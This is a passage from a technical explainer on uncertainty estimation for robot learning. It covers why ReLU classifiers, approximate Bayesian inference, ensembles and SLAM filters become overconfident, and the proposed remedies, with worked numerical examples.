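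The search does most harm when the size of the errors varies between actions, as it usually does. Suppose that 90 of the 100 actions resemble the training data and have errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the other 10 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If every action is actually worth 70, the highest estimate averages about 75 among the familiar actions and about 85 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner therefore picks an unfamiliar action roughly 97% of the time. A test on randomly chosen candidates would mostly measure the small errors, even though the robot mostly meets the large ones in use.

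Planning over several steps adds to this problem. Ten options at each of five steps make 100,000 plans, though the effective number is smaller because similar plans share much of their error. The model also uses its own predictions as inputs, and these can drift away from its training data, much as the states a cloned policy visits can.

One remedy is to choose the action with one model and predict its value with another. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model's prediction for the chosen action averages 70, the correct value, but two networks trained on the same data are unlikely to have independent errors. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, half of the overestimate remains, and the second model's prediction for the action chosen from 100 would be about 76. An alternative is to subtract a penalty from the predicted values of uncertain actions,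 but this works only if the model's uncertainty is higher where its errors are larger.

The arithmetic shows the direction of the error but not its size on any real robot. An imperfect model can still be good enough. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber in which an agent learned to act inside a learned model of its world that was far from perfect. Engineers can measure the error on their own system by logging the predicted and achieved values of each plan the robot executes. They have to use executed plans because accuracy on the original log doesn't reflect the plan selection that causes the error.

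## Why a trained network stays confident far from its data

A planner can avoid unfamiliar actions only if the model's uncertainty is higher for them. But in a large class of neural networks, once an input is far from the training data, a classifier becomes more confident as the input moves farther away. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

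### Scores that grow in a straight line

A classifier computes a score for each of K classes, s_1 to s_K, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))

Only the differences between scores matter. With two classes and a score difference d, the leading class gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is 50% when d is 0 and approaches 100% as d grows. The proof shows that d usually grows without limit:

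1. At any given input, each ReLU is either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so each score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. A network with N units has at most 2^N such patterns. They divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it.
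3. Multiply an input x by a growing number β, so that the point βx travels outwards along a ray. It can't return to a region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance it stays in the same region for good.
4. In that last region, the difference between two scores is β × slope + constant. Unless the slope is exactly zero, the difference grows in proportion to β, and the probability of the class with the steepest score tends to 1.

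The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no region gives two classes identical weights. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating that condition. The proof allows for convolutional layers, residual connections and max pooling, so it covers most image classifiers of its time.

Suppose the score difference grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. At distance 2 it is 1, and the confidence is 73%. At distance 20 it is 10, and the confidence is 99.995%. The network has seen no data at distance 20, and the extra confidence comes only from extrapolating the linear trend.

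Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant T, so the score still grows linearly with distance, but more slowly. With T = 5, the confidence at distance 20 falls to 88%, but at distance 100 it is still 99.995%. Confidence also falls to 55% at distance 2, where the original 73% may have been correct. For any finite T, confidence still approaches 100% as distance grows. A rule that makes the robot abstain when confidence is low also misses these distant inputs, because their confidence is high.

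Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of these points, every score is close to zero, so the class probabilities are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues derive a distance beyond which confidence stays below a given level. With two classes, bumps of the form e^(−r²) and weights that differ by 10 in total between the classes, confidence is below 55% at any input more than about 2.2 units from every training point. They call a similar result for neural networks an important open problem.

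Their remedy instead changes the training by adding noise images to each batch, searching around each one for the variant on which the network is most confident, and penalising that confidence. This lowers confidence on noise and on some unrelated images, but the scores are still linear in the outermost regions. In a later test, a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 still had 100% average confidence on noise images scaled up by a factor of 2,000.

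### A Gaussian over the last layer

That test comes from Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, which traces the problem to the use of a single set of weights. Their repair leaves all layers but the last as they are. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features φ, and the last layer computes the score as w·φ. Instead of one weight vector w, they use a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. (They fit it with a Laplace approximation, which takes the Gaussian's width from the curvature of the training loss.)

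With two classes, the score then has mean μ·φ and variance φᵀΣφ. Averaging the probability over this distribution gives approximately

confidence = σ( |mean| / √(1 + (π/8) × variance) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Far out on a ray, the features grow in proportion to distance, so the mean does too, while the variance grows with the square of distance. The square root in the denominator then grows as fast as the numerator, and the ratio approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limiting confidence is at most σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ)), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance of the Gaussian in its narrowest direction.

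The limit is below 1 but can be very close to it. In the two-class example, suppose the standard deviation of the score per unit of distance is 0.5 for a wide Gaussian and 0.1 for a narrow one.

| Distance | No repair | Temperature T = 5 | Wide Gaussian | Narrow Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 73% | 55% | 70% | 73% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 88% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 200 | over 99.999% | over 99.999% | 83% | 99.96% |

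The narrow Gaussian satisfies the theorem, but a robot that calls for help only when confidence is below 90% would not call at distance 20 or 200.

Kristiadi and colleagues found something similar in experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They tested networks on letters from the EMNIST set and on "far-away" noise, which is random pixels multiplied by 2,000. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen digit gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen letter, so chance is 50%. Some networks had ordinary training, while others had outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images to the training data and penalises confidence on them.

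| Training | Gaussian over | Confidence on test digits | Confidence on far-away noise | AUROC, digits against letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | nothing | 99.2% | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| Ordinary | last layer | 98.4% | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| Ordinary | all layers | 92.9% | 55.6% | 89.6% |
| Outlier exposure | nothing | 99.6% | 99.9% | 96.0% |
| Outlier exposure | last layer | 97.8% | 66.0% | 94.3% |
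| Outlier exposure | all layers | 99.4% | 49.8% | 95.9% |

The last-layer repair barely changed the ordinary network's confidence on far-away noise. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues of the covariance may have been too small, as in the narrow column above. The same repair cut the confidence of the network with outlier exposure from 99.9% to 66.0% on this noise, but made it slightly worse at detecting letters, so improvement on distant noise is poor evidence of improvement on nearby letters.

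The last-layer repair did much better on CIFAR-10, where confidence on far-away noise fell from 98.7% to 17.4%. It increased the prediction time for the test set only from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. The all-layer version in the table took 151 seconds, a difference that matters on a robot with a fixed control rate.

The width of the Gaussian is partly a free choice. A wider prior over the weights lowers confidence far from the training data, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. On a two-class version of MNIST, the repair reduced confidence from 100% to 67.5% on distant noise and from 99.9% to 79.4% on ordinary test digits. It leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width using random noise as the unfamiliar data, so an engineer who expects other kinds of unfamiliar input might need a different width.

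### Bringing confidence down to chance

Ideally, a classifier with no relevant data would give all classes the same probability. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) achieve this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by making the variance of the network's output grow faster than the square of the distance from the training data.

Far enough from the data, a finite ReLU network is linear in any direction because no further unit switches on. The extension adds imaginary ReLUs at regular intervals out to infinity, each with a random weight of mean zero. A ReLU that switches on at position c contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)² at position x. Summing these contributions from 0 to x gives a variance proportional to x³, so the standard deviation grows as x^1.5. The mean score is unchanged and still grows only in proportion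 to x. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation therefore shrinks towards zero, and the confidence tends to 1/K for K classes. The proof relies on two approximations, a linearized network and a formula for averaging the softmax.

Convergence can be slow. If the narrow Gaussian in the example gains an extra variance of 0.01 × distance³, confidence is 73% at distance 2, 85% at distance 20 and 64% at distance 200.

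The extension is designed to add very little variance near the training data, so that it doesn't disturb good predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore does little for unfamiliar inputs nearby, so they also apply it to the network's internal features. With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted fell from 24.8% to 3.6% on MNIST, but only from 69.5% to 63.0% on CIFAR-100. Tuning the method on unfamiliar images also made calibration on familiar ones slightly worse. They explain that unfamiliar images often lie close to the training data, and a single multiplier can't give high variance to one group and low variance to the other.

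Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, leave the scores alone and model the inputs explicitly. They fit one density to the familiar images and another to a broad collection of unrelated images, and then mix the network's answer with an even split over the M classes:

p(y | x) = w(x) × network's probability + (1 − w(x)) × 1/M

Here w(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)), where p_in and p_out are Gaussian mixture densities for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. If every component of p_out is wider than every component of p_in, then p_in becomes negligible relative to p_out far from the data, so w(x) approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/M.

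For instance, suppose there are two classes, the inputs are one-dimensional and λ = 1. Both densities are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the familiar density and 10 for the other. Even if the network itself is 100% confident everywhere, the mixture's confidence is 95% at the centre, 79% at distance 2 and 50.2% at distance 4.

Meinke and Hein prove a formula for the distance beyond which none of the M classes gets a probability above (1 + ε)/M, for any chosen ε. They also prove an upper limit on the confidence at every point in a ball around a given input, which is a stronger guarantee than a test on samples. When they searched for high-confidence images inside balls where their own limit was 1.1/M, or 11% with ten classes, every other detection method they tried failed on at least one dataset.

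The second guarantee covers a weakness of the Gaussian repairs. Kristiadi and colleagues took images of random noise and changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to raise the ordinary network's confidence, keeping every pixel within that scale. The CIFAR-10 network was 100% confident on these images. It was still 99.7% confident with the Gaussian over its last layer and 99.2% confident with the Gaussian over all layers.

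But both of Meinke and Hein's guarantees depend on a distance between images, which they calculate from pixel values and adjust for how pixels vary together in the training set. A guarantee about random noise doesn't imply low confidence on a clear photograph of an unknown object. Meinke and Hein chose Gaussian mixtures because they could control how these models behave far from the data. They note that more powerful density models exist, but that those sometimes assign high likelihood to images unlike their training set.

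### Shifts that stay near the data

How much of this applies to robots depends on how far their inputs can get from the training data. A camera's pixel values have a fixed range, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to such inputs. An image of a pan on a sofa or a parcel in slippery film still has pixel values within that range. Darkness moves pixel values towards zero, while the theorem concerns inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers. It is more relevant to force and torque readings. If a contact classifier trained on forces of up to 5 newtons receives a reading of 100 newtons in a collision, that input is far outside the training data. The theorem still doesn't give the distance at which confidence becomes high.

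The proof also doesn't apply directly to transformers, the architecture behind most VLA policies. Their attention and normalization steps aren't piecewise linear, so their scores don't necessarily grow with distance.

Networks can also be overconfident on inputs near their training data, for a different reason. The MNIST network with ordinary training averaged 82% confidence on letters, though none of its ten answers could be right. One cause is feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same internal features as familiar ones (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*).

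Suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the class depends only on x₁, and x₂ is close to zero throughout training. A network can classify perfectly with the single feature φ = x₁. It then gives the input (3, 50) the same confidence as (3, 0). The last-layer Gaussian doesn't help, because its variance φᵀΣφ depends only on φ, so it is also the same for both inputs. For the grasp predictor, x₂ could be the shine of a film wrapper, which the laboratory parcels never had.

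Nothing in ordinary training makes a network keep x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that one popular method, deep kernel learning, even rewards collapse, in which different inputs get nearly the same features. The method feeds a network's features into a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training points. Once the model fits the data, the rest of the training objective is a complexity penalty, the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix of similarities between training inputs. For two inputs with similarity k and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². It is 1.21 if their features are far apart (k = 0) and 0.21 if they coincide (k = 1), so training can reduce the penalty by pushing features together.

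In a two-dimensional demonstration, an unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a point from an unrelated area landed on top of one class's training data. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows that test accuracy alone cannot reveal this collapse, using a toy dataset on which networks performed equally well.

### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart

The usual countermeasure is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much the network may shrink or stretch distances:

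a × distance between inputs ≤ distance between features ≤ b × distance between inputs

The lower limit prevents collapse as long as a is above zero, and the upper limit keeps the features of similar inputs close together so that the network can still generalize. A residual layer, which computes x + g(x), satisfies both limits if g multiplies distances by at most L, where L is less than 1. The features of two inputs are then at least (1 − L) times as far apart as the inputs themselves. Engineers control L with spectral normalization, which rescales the weights of each layer.

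Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested the constraint on deep kernel learning models trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Without the constraint, one model had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, despite 93.6% accuracy; with it, the AUROC was 0.959. A second model improved from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the constrained and unconstrained versions used different network architectures, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) supports this caution. In its experiments, such constraints reduced collapse, but mostly through the residual connections. An alternative, training the network to reconstruct its input from its features, did not prevent some features from collapsing completely.

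The formal guarantee is weaker than these scores. With L = 0.5, ten residual layers could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) reports that most work of this kind gets better results with L above 1, where the guarantee no longer holds.

Even a perfect guarantee would require a suitable measure of distance between inputs, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes as difficult to choose for high-dimensional data. A thin transparent film that can make the parcel slip changes few pixels, while a slight turn of the camera changes nearly all of them and may leave the grasp just as easy. A network that preserves pixel distances would therefore place the turned view further from its training data than the image with the film. A hidden change in the motors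 leaves the first image unchanged, so no constraint on the features can separate the two cases.

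## How approximate inference distorts uncertainty

Roy and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to approximate inference algorithms. If they are right, computing something closer to exact Bayesian inference should give a robot more accurate uncertainty, especially on unfamiliar inputs. The common approximations do lose uncertainty, as simple arithmetic can show. But when researchers applied near-exact inference to neural networks, the networks were less accurate than ordinarily trained ones on many kinds of input that differed from the training data.

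### The exact prediction

For a network with weights w and training data D, the exact Bayesian average over models is an integral:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, apply this integral to a mobile robot. There, x is a camera image with a planned sequence of actions, and y is whether the robot will collide. The first factor is the collision probability from a network with weights w. The second is the posterior, which weights each setting by its plausibility after training:

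p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | w′) p(w′) dw′

Here p(w) is the prior, a distribution over weights that engineers choose before training. The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights by running the network on the training data. The denominator is hard to compute because it integrates over all possible settings. For a network with a million weights, a grid with only ten values per weight has 10^1,000,000 points.

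*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes approximating the posterior either by drawing samples from it or by fitting a simpler distribution to it through optimization. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, uses gradients to move through the space of weights, and its samples follow the true posterior if it runs for long enough. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) calls it the most precise tool for sampling from the posterior. The paper's experiments spread the computation over hundreds of specialised chips, so robots use substitutes that need less computation.

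### A single fit and independent weights

Ordinary training is the substitute for exact inference that takes the least compute. It keeps only a single best fit, so it tends towards overconfidence. With a penalty on large weights, training searches for the weights w that maximize log p(D | w) + log p(w).

Mean-field variational inference keeps a distribution over the weights, but models each weight as an independent Gaussian. It chooses the product of these Gaussians, q, to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior p, which is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. This average becomes very large if q puts probability where p has almost none, so q tends to stay within the regions where p is substantial.

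Suppose the true posterior over two weights is Gaussian, each weight has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix are 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 1/0.19. For independent Gaussians with variances v₁ and v₂, the divergence is, up to a constant,

½ × (v₁/0.19 + v₂/0.19 − log v₁ − log v₂)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives v₁ = v₂ = 0.19. This is the variance each weight would have if the other were known exactly, and it is less than a fifth of the correct value.

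The effect on predictions depends on the input. With a correlation of 0.9, the data determine the difference between the weights much more precisely than their sum. An input with features (1, −1) counts as familiar because its score depends on the difference, whereas the score of an input with features (1, 1) depends on the less certain sum. The table assumes that both inputs have a mean score of 2 and uses the same averaging formula as for the last-layer Gaussian.

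| Method | Score variance, familiar | Score variance, unfamiliar | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact posterior | 0.20 | 3.80 | 87% | 78% |
| Mean-field | 0.38 | 0.38 | 87% | 87% |
| Single fit | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

Mean-field inference overstates the variance for the familiar input and understates it by a factor of ten for the unfamiliar one. Overall uncertainty is too low, but the worse problem is that both inputs now have the same uncertainty, so a robot cannot use an uncertainty threshold to tell them apart.

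### Dropout and the gap between two clusters

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with almost no change to an ordinary network. Standard dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version, as *Scaling Up Bayesian Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2023) describes it, keeps dropout on at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate.

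For a network with one hidden layer, the spread has a simple formula. Let h_i(x) be the output of hidden unit i, a_i its weight in the final score, and q the probability of keeping a unit. If the kept units are scaled up so that the average score doesn't change, then

variance = (1 − q)/q × Σ a_i² h_i(x)²

The number of training examples doesn't appear in the variance formula. If ten times as much data led to the same weights, the uncertainty would be the same, although the exact posterior would normally be much narrower. The variance also quadruples when all the h_i double. This is consistent with the 2025 review *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics*, which notes that dropout uncertainty can grow for inputs of large magnitude and vary in scale between datasets.

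The formula also limits where uncertainty can appear. With ReLU units, each h_i(x)² is zero up to some point and then curves upwards, so each term is a convex function of the input, and so is their sum. Between two points, a convex function never rises above the larger of its values at those points. For example, suppose a grasp predictor takes only the width of a parcel as input and was trained on parcels about 10 cm or about 50 cm wide. If the dropout variance is 0.01 at both widths, it is at most 0.01 at 30 cm, where the predictor has no training data.

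Foong and Burt (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that both dropout and mean-field Gaussians have this kind of limitation in networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. In some simple cases, neither can represent substantially higher uncertainty between two well-separated regions of low uncertainty. Their experiments give strong evidence that exact inference doesn't have this problem, and therefore that the approximation causes it rather than the network. Under exact inference, the many functions that fit both clusters of training data can differ between the clusters, which raises the uncertainty there.

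For deeper networks, suitable mean-field and dropout distributions provably exist. However, variational inference doesn't necessarily find one, and similar gaps persisted in the paper's experiments. A robot could easily meet such inputs, since engineers often collect data at a few settings and expect the model to cover the range between them.

### Laplace approximations and ensembles

A Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the single best fit. It would be exact in the two-weight example, because the posterior there is Gaussian. But a full covariance matrix for a million weights has 10¹² entries, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Engineers therefore often keep only the diagonal of the training loss's curvature matrix, which again gives a variance of 0.19 in the two-weight example. Alternatively, they restrict the Gaussian to the last layer, which can leave confidence close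 to 100% far from the data.

The Gaussian also covers only one peak of the posterior. Suppose a weight's posterior has two equal peaks, at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weight's variance is 9.25, but a Laplace approximation at either peak gives 0.25. This error matters if the peaks fit the training data equally well but give different predictions elsewhere, though it is harmless if both describe the same function, as they do when two hidden units swap places. A Laplace approximation can also be too wide if the posterior is flat at its peak and then falls off steeply.

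An ensemble can reach several peaks of the posterior because engineers train each network separately from a different random start. But it does not capture the width of each peak, and a small ensemble can miss predictions that only a minority of plausible networks make. Suppose one in ten plausible networks predicts that a grasp will fail. Even under the optimistic assumption that an ensemble's five members are independent draws from the posterior, all five will predict success 59% of the time.

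In practice, ensemble members share their data and architecture. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that members often converge to similar functions, and that their disagreement can follow aleatoric noise more closely than the density of the data. Convergence makes an ensemble too confident. When disagreement follows noise instead, a robot could ask for more demonstrations of a task that is random.

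Combining dropout with an ensemble of networks can help. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, note that dropout alone has been overconfident on novel observations. For a simulated robot that avoids pedestrians, they trained five networks on different resamples of the data and ran each with twenty dropout patterns. Running them took 32 milliseconds per step. In a simplified test, all the training obstacles were on the agent's right. When obstacles appeared on the left, the networks made wrong predictions, but their uncertainty rose in that direction.

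### False certainty in robot maps

In all of these examples, the overconfidence could still come from the data or the network. Robot mapping provides a clearer case, in which the sensor model is correct, the measurement errors are independent, and only the approximation causes overconfidence.

In simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), a robot estimates its own position and the positions of landmarks together. An extended Kalman filter represents all these unknowns with one Gaussian. The sensor equations are nonlinear, so the filter replaces them at each step with linear approximations at the current estimate.

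In 2001, Julier and Uhlmann, in *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, considered a parked vehicle that repeatedly measures the distance and direction of one beacon. These measurements are relative to the vehicle, so they can never reveal which way it faces. In the simulation, the standard deviation of the heading started at 5°. By the end of the run the variance was below 6% of its initial value, which puts the standard deviation at about 1.2°. The false information arises as follows:

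1. After the first measurement, the filter places the beacon on the map. If the heading is wrong by a small angle, the beacon is wrong by that angle times its distance, and the filter stores this link in its covariance matrix.
2. The next measurement contains different noise, so the beacon's estimated direction changes slightly. The filter recalculates its straight-line approximation for the new direction.
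3. A heading error turns the vehicle and the beacon together, so it should have no effect on the predicted measurement. But the stored link and the new approximation belong to different directions, and their effects no longer cancel.
4. The filter treats the remainder as evidence about the heading and reduces the variance.

The beacon was about 120 metres away. If its estimated direction changes by 1°, a heading error of 5° (0.087 radians) appears to change the predicted distance by 120 × sin(1°) × 0.087, or about 18 cm, when the true change is zero. The problem remains even if we assume a noisier sensor, because the cancellation fails for any finite amount of noise.

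Short tests can miss this. Julier and Uhlmann also simulated a vehicle driving in a circle among five beacons. Its errors stayed within the stated limits for the first 3,000 steps, but the map had become inconsistent before step 5,000. They point out that most published tests at the time covered only a few hundred steps.

Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis proved a general version of this result in *Analysis and Improvement of the Consistency of Extended Kalman Filter based SLAM* (2008). When the filter linearizes at its latest estimates, the approximate system has more observable directions (those about which the measurements carry information) than the real one, so the covariance shrinks in directions where the robot has learned nothing. To correct this, they linearize at the first available estimate of each quantity, which restores the correct number of observable directions, and they report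 better consistency. Linearizing at these older estimates is locally less accurate but can give more accurate uncertainty.

### Classifiers that average over models

The road-sign experiment by Grimmett and colleagues roughly tests whether averaging over models helps in learned perception, because its seven classifiers differ in how many models they use for a prediction. The table gives the lowest and highest average entropy over the five unseen signs, where 1 is an even split.

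| Classifier | Models behind a prediction | Normalised entropy on unseen signs | Approximate probability of one wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LogitBoost | one | 0.01–0.06 | over 99% |
| Linear support vector machine | one | 0.18–0.71 | 97–81% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | one | 0.41–0.64 | 92–84% |
| Random forest | 500 trees | 0.39–0.90 | 92–68% |
| Gaussian process, linear | a distribution | 0.57–0.93 | 87–66% |
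| Gaussian process, non-linear | a distribution | 0.55–0.93 | 87–65% |
| Informative vector machine | a distribution, from 40% of the data | 0.54–0.93 | 88–65% |

The classifiers that average over models were generally more uncertain than those that use a single model, but the ranges overlap, and LogitBoost is the only extreme case. The Gaussian process classifiers also rely on approximate inference, so the comparison is between a single model and an approximate average.

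Grimmett and colleagues then tested whether the extra uncertainty led to better decisions. They trained the classifiers on images of traffic lights in Paris, pedestrians, and cars in a German city, and used each one to decide whether to stop or go. An unnecessary stop carried a penalty of 1, and driving on towards an object carried a penalty of C, which they varied from 1 to ten million. Going has the lower expected penalty only if the probability of an object is below 1/(1 + C). They originally concluded that classifiers that average over models make better decisions.

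A corrigendum withdraws this conclusion. Because of a limit in the calibration software, the support vector machines never output a probability between roughly one in a million and 0.0025, and some outputs that should have been in this range were below it. With C = 1,000, the vehicle stops if the output is 0.002, because going would have an average loss of 2, but it goes if the software returns one in a million instead.

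After they fixed this, the support vector machines made better decisions, but still made some catastrophic ones. In further runs, the linear Gaussian process classifier also made catastrophic errors on the car images. The random forest avoided the worst mistakes only because all its predictions were uncertain. Grimmett and colleagues now conclude that the differences between real classifiers were too small to affect decisions consistently.

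The paper still argues that it matters whether a model is uncertain in the cases it gets wrong. In a simulation of two classifiers, both wrong 25% of the time, one made errors at every level of confidence and the other only near 50%. The second classifier's loss was never higher than the first's, whatever the value of C. The paper therefore supports Roy and colleagues' claim about overconfidence, but it doesn't show that averaging over models makes a robot safer.

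### When near-exact inference does worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, tested the diagnosis directly by comparing Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with a single fit and with an ensemble of ten. Even for small networks, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took several hours on eight graphics processors and produced 90 sampled networks to average over.

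On clean CIFAR-10 test images, a 20-layer residual network was over 5 percentage points more accurate with near-exact inference than with a single fit. But on heavily pixelated versions of the images, its accuracy was 44% with near-exact inference and 69% with the single fit. For a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, one version of near-exact inference was no better than guessing on images with added fog or brightness, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%.

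Some inputs never vary in training. In the handwritten digits, pixels near the border are always black, with a value of zero. Multiplying such a pixel by any weight gives zero, so the training data contain no information about the weight, and its posterior equals its prior. A single fit sets the weight to zero because only the penalty on large weights acts on it. The Bayesian average keeps every value that the prior allows. If fog then turns the border grey, the average includes networks that multiply the grey pixels by random weights.

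These random contributions cancel in a linear model's average score, leaving only extra uncertainty, but they don't cancel in a network. Suppose a hidden ReLU receives −1 from the digit, so its output should be zero. If 100 border pixels now have the value 0.3 and their weights have a standard deviation of 1, they add noise with a standard deviation of 3. The ReLU removes only the negative values, so its average output rises from 0 to about 0.76, and later layers receive a signal unrelated to the digit.

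Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same happens for any linear combination of inputs that stays constant during training. In convolutional networks, the relevant combinations are those within small patches of the image. They checked the mechanism by adding noise to the digits. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least damaged the Bayesian average but not the single fit. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

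This also explains why cruder methods avoid the problem. Each member of an ensemble is a single fit with these weights near zero, and dropout modifies how a single fit is trained. Ensembles may therefore perform well under shift, as Ovadia and colleagues reported, partly because they depart from exact inference.

These results measure accuracy, not calibration, and exact inference might suit a robot better. In the earlier example, x₂ is the shine of a film wrapper and is zero for every training parcel. Suppose the score is x₁ plus a weight times x₂, and the input is (3, 50). A single fit ignores x₂ and is 95% confident. If the prior on the weight has a standard deviation of 1, the exact average is 52%. That is a much better answer if the shiny wrapper makes the parcel slippery, but it makes the robot call for help unnecessarily if the shine is harmless glare. The training data can't show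 which is true, so the answer depends on the prior.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore changed the prior to give low variance to first-layer weights along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. With this prior, near-exact inference became competitive with ensembles on many shifts, though it still did worse than a single fit on images with altered contrast. Using such a prior amounts to assuming that whatever stayed constant in training is irrelevant. This is reasonable for image noise, but it could be dangerous for a force sensor that read zero throughout training because the robot never hit anything.

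### Certainty about a wrong model

In the border-pixel case, the posterior stays too wide. A posterior can also become narrow even though none of the candidate models is right.

Suppose an engineer considers only two hypotheses about a gripper, that it succeeds 60% of the time or 90% of the time, and gives them equal prior probability. The true rate is 80%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the observed successes match the true rate, exact Bayesian inference gives the following:

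| Grasps | Successes | Posterior probability of the 90% hypothesis | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 62% | 78% |
| 100 | 80 | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| 1,000 | 800 | over 99.999% | 90.0% |

After ten grasps, the prediction is nearly right and the epistemic uncertainty (the uncertainty between the hypotheses) is large, but after 1,000 grasps the prediction is wrong by 10 points and that uncertainty has almost vanished. The posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and nothing in the calculation indicates that this hypothesis is also wrong.

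When a robot's model leaves out something that affects the outcome, even the exact posterior can be overconfident. For example, if a policy has no input that reflects the stiffness of the motors, all plausible settings of its weights may still agree after the stiffness changes, and so may all members of an ensemble. Fixing this requires a wider set of hypotheses or another measurement, because a better approximation of the same posterior would only reproduce the agreement more accurately.

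### Uncertainty without a posterior over weights

McAllister and colleagues argue more broadly that a model only learns to handle inputs like those in its training data, however well a method approximates the posterior, and that more data of the same kind won't change this. A network trained only on city driving may give confident, wrong or unpredictable answers on a country road.

McAllister and colleagues therefore add a second, generative model that turns an unfamiliar image into several familiar ones that might correspond to it. The collision predictor then runs on each. If only the colour of a ceiling is unusual, the familiar versions should all lead to the same prediction, and the uncertainty stays low. A strange obstacle should produce versions that differ, and so predictions that differ too. This improved four standard methods, Bayesian and non-Bayesian, in simulation and on data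 from a remote-controlled car. It comes with no guarantee, because the generative model was also trained only on familiar images and can itself behave unpredictably on others.

For a current VLA policy, Keller and colleagues avoid the posterior over weights altogether. They leave the trained policy unchanged, take the internal features (embeddings) that it computes for each observation, and calculate how well the training demonstrations cover that region of feature space. Their measure is the variance of a Gaussian process, which has an exact formula:

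u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

Here z is the new embedding, Z holds the embeddings from the demonstrations, k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as distance increases, K contains the similarities between demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. With a single demonstration and λ = 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at the demonstration itself, 0.64 at a distance of one bandwidth (the length scale of k) and 0.98 at two bandwidths.

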